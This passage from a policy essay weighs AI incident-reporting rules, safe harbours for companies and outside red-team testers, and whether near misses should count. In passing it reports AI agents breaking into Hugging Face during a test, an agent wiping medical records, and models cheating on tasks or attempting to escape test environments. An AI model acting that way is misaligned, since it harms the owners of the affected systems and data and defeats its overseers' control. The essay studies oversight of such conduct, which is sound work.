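Confidentiality mainly helps company researchers, at the expense of academics, and companies can abuse it by marking everything secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers. Fully anonymous reports, where even the recipient doesn't know who filed, protect employees better from retaliation, but investigators have no one to call when a report leaves out something important.

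### Documents that companies already have

AI companies already have much of the information a government might ask for, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They estimate compute for their budgets, write up safety tests before a release and keep records of failures. If the government accepts these documents as they are, researchers don't have to write the same account twice. California's law already allows some reuse of existing documents. Reuse helps university groups less because they may have only a notebook and some code.

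Internal documents from different companies will be hard to compare, since one company may report the worst result of a test and another the average. A cover sheet with a few common figures would make comparison easier. Employees may also start writing these documents with the regulator in mind and discuss real problems by phone. A government can still require companies to preserve certain technical logs, which computers produce automatically, so engineers wouldn't have to write more.

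### Review dates that have consequences

The old American limits on computer exports show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers be able to change both the threshold and what it measures. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission some of this flexibility. Besides compute, the Commission may consider the size of a model's training data, its test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also warn the Commission about a risky model that falls below the compute threshold.

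Revising a reporting rule as technology changes keeps information coming, but it makes the rule less predictable. A university group planning a three-year project may not know whether it will have to report in the third year. Revisions could therefore take effect only after a fixed notice period, except when they address urgent dangers.

A duty to review a threshold is weak if the agency can publish a study and leave the number alone. An expiry date is stronger because officials have to decide whether to renew or replace the threshold before it lapses, for example after three years. But companies that dislike reporting may lobby for delay until the whole duty expires. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing in a default, such as doubling the compute threshold, that takes effect if officials do nothing.

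### Safe harbours for companies that report on themselves

GovAI recommends that governments try safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, and Kolt and colleagues include protection from liability in their framework. The effect of such protection depends on whether it covers the report or the event it describes.

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a hospital's records and the company reports it. If the law protects only the report, the hospital's lawyers cannot use it in court, but they can still prove what happened from the hospital's own computer logs. If the law protects the company from liability for the event, the hospital may have to bear its losses. Protecting only the report removes one reason for companies to stay silent, without requiring victims to give up compensation so that the government can get information.

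Some evidence from medicine supports this approach. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than a change in the number of reports, and a company has more to lose than an individual doctor. Still, fear of liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting.

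A company could abuse the protection by attaching embarrassing old documents to a report to keep them out of court. The law can prevent this by protecting only what the company writes for the report. It can also withdraw protection from anyone who reports late on purpose or hides important facts.

### Safe harbours for people who test other companies' AI

Outside testers need a different kind of protection, because they mainly fear the company whose system they are testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports a safe harbour for them and stresses that it is separate from any protection for developers.

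*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how fear of reprisal from AI companies affects research. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Some testers waited to see what others could do without being penalized, chose milder attacks, or showed their results only to people they knew. Much of the work concentrated on models such as Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download it and test it without an account that a company could close. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do such research. It leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it may understate the chilling effect.

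The proposal has two parts:

- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers under laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks.
- A technical safe harbour, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake.

In return, testers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and stop if they come across private data. They normally keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, so the company can fix the problem.

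Someone has to decide who is acting in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves under their policies, which would let a company withdraw protection from a critic. Longpre and colleagues proposed judging researchers by their conduct, without leaving the company as the only judge. A criminal could still claim to be a researcher, but would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

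Protecting accounts is harder, because a tester trying to get bomb instructions looks much like a criminal. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for access to Meta's social media data. Researchers could also appeal a suspension to an independent reviewer. Advance approval prevents interruptions but favours people with the right connections. Anyone could appeal, including the artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he investigated whether it copied existing images, but their work would stop while they waited.

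In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their software, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if someone else does. These promises do not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's Ilona Cohen said that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

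Adoption is voluntary, so a company that dislikes scrutiny can refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies can put such promises in their contracts without waiting for a law, but a law could require every large developer to make them. Unlike an exemption, this protection doesn't reduce the information the government receives, and it gives officials a second source for checking what developers report.

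### Should near misses count?

GovAI's September 2026 brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations that would widen the duty to report and increase what happens afterwards. They would affect researchers in different ways:

| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect on company researchers |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | More reports to write |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | Reports on experiments as well as products |
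| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Rare but long interviews |
| Make it easier to trace an AI agent to its developer | Engineering work, mostly at the start |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Storage costs, and little writing if the system is automatic |
| Try out safe harbours | Less risk in being candid |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Follow-up work, but also warnings from other developers |

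The argument for counting near misses is that they are much more common than incidents that cause serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A rule limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents. Catastrophes caused by AI should be rarer still, and a government cannot reasonably wait for several before looking for a pattern. The same reasoning supports reports on training and internal use, because incidents can also happen before a model is released. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model.

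Critics worry that reporting rules will produce too many reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews, because broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among useless ones. It also warns of reporting fatigue if companies have to use several separate systems. AI training could make the volume much larger, because a developer may have a model attempt millions of tasks. If the model cheats on one in a thousand, a duty to report every near miss, taken literally, would produce thousands of reports from one experiment.

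GovAI's supporters can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that California started with a narrow definition, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Widening it now would therefore follow the state report's own advice. A rule can also define near misses narrowly, for example by covering an agent that reaches a computer outside its test environment but not one that cheats on a practice problem. Repeated failures of the same kind could go into one report.

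A harder concern to answer, which Kolt and colleagues share, is that reporting will discourage testing. If a worrying result leads to an outside investigation and a compulsory repair plan, a manager has a reason to cancel the test. A safe harbour would help, and a law could require certain tests so that companies couldn't avoid bad results by not testing. But a law can't require a test that a researcher has only just devised, and that test may be the one that finds a new problem.

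A reasonable compromise would treat unexpected incidents differently from the results of deliberate tests. If a model escapes during ordinary work, the company would have to report it quickly. If researchers test whether a model will try to escape, and it does, they could include the result in a quarterly summary without triggering an investigation. Officials would learn some important results up to three months late, so immediate dangers would need an exception. Companies might also describe an accident as a planned test. A dated test plan written before the experiment would make that harder.

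*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more demanding system. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to break into a realistic computer system. If an outside researcher then showed that the model could do most of the work of such a break-in, the developer would probably have to file a report.

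This definition adapts to each model and includes near misses automatically, but it also gives companies a reason to make few claims and word them vaguely. Academic researchers would not have to file anything, because the duty covers only providers of frontier models. The duty applies only after public release, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. GovAI's approach would cover more of the research process, while Ortega's would require faster reports on a wider range of evidence about released models.

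Reports also don't all need to go to the same place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, emphasises getting timely, usable information to the right people. If an agent escapes through a flaw in widely used testing software, other developers need to know within hours, but a regulator may be able to wait for a fuller account.

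### Three organisations under three rules

An invented example shows how much the design can matter. It has a university group of 10 people, a start-up of 30 and a frontier developer of 3,000, each of whom works 2,000 hours a year. During the year, 13 things happen that the government would want to know:

- The frontier developer carries out four very large training runs, has one incident that causes serious harm, and has six serious near misses.
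- The university group trains a small biological model that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.
- The start-up's AI agent wipes a customer's medical records.

Under a broad duty, everyone must report every training run and every unexpected behaviour. Each organisation spends 200 hours a year on administration and five hours on each report. The university files 40 reports, the start-up 80 and the frontier developer 5,000.

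A threshold duty covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The frontier developer spends 200 hours on administration, 10 hours on a notice for each large training run, 80 hours on each of four quarterly summaries, and 40 hours on the harmful incident. The summaries do not include near misses.

The tiered duty follows the National Academies' principle of matching rules to risk. The frontier developer does the same work as under the threshold duty and also files 30 near-miss reports that take 10 hours each. The smaller organisations spend four hours checking a short list of dangerous activities and serious harms. The university then spends six hours on a notice about its biological model, and the start-up spends 26 hours on its incident.

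| | Broad duty | Threshold duty | Tiered duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 400 hours (2% of working time) | 0 | 10 hours (0.05%) |
| Start-up | 600 hours (1%) | 0 | 30 hours (0.05%) |
| Frontier developer | 25,200 hours (0.42%) | 600 hours (0.01%) | 900 hours (0.015%) |
| Reports | 5,120 | 9 | 41 |
| Important facts in the reports | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| Important facts that officials notice | About 5 | 5 | 13 |

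The last row assumes officials can read 500 reports carefully. Under the broad duty, they could sort the reports by compute and find the four large training runs immediately. If they chose the rest of the 500 at random, they would probably find only one of the other nine facts. They would learn about as much as under the threshold duty, but the three organisations would spend more than 40 times as many hours.

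The tiered duty does so well in the example partly because officials listed the right dangers and the developer reported honestly. If the list omitted biological models and the developer left out half of its serious near misses, officials would learn nine of the 13 facts. If an AI system could reliably pick out all 13 facts from the 5,120 reports filed under the broad duty, officials would learn as much as under the tiered duty, but the university group would still spend 400 hours on reporting instead of 10.
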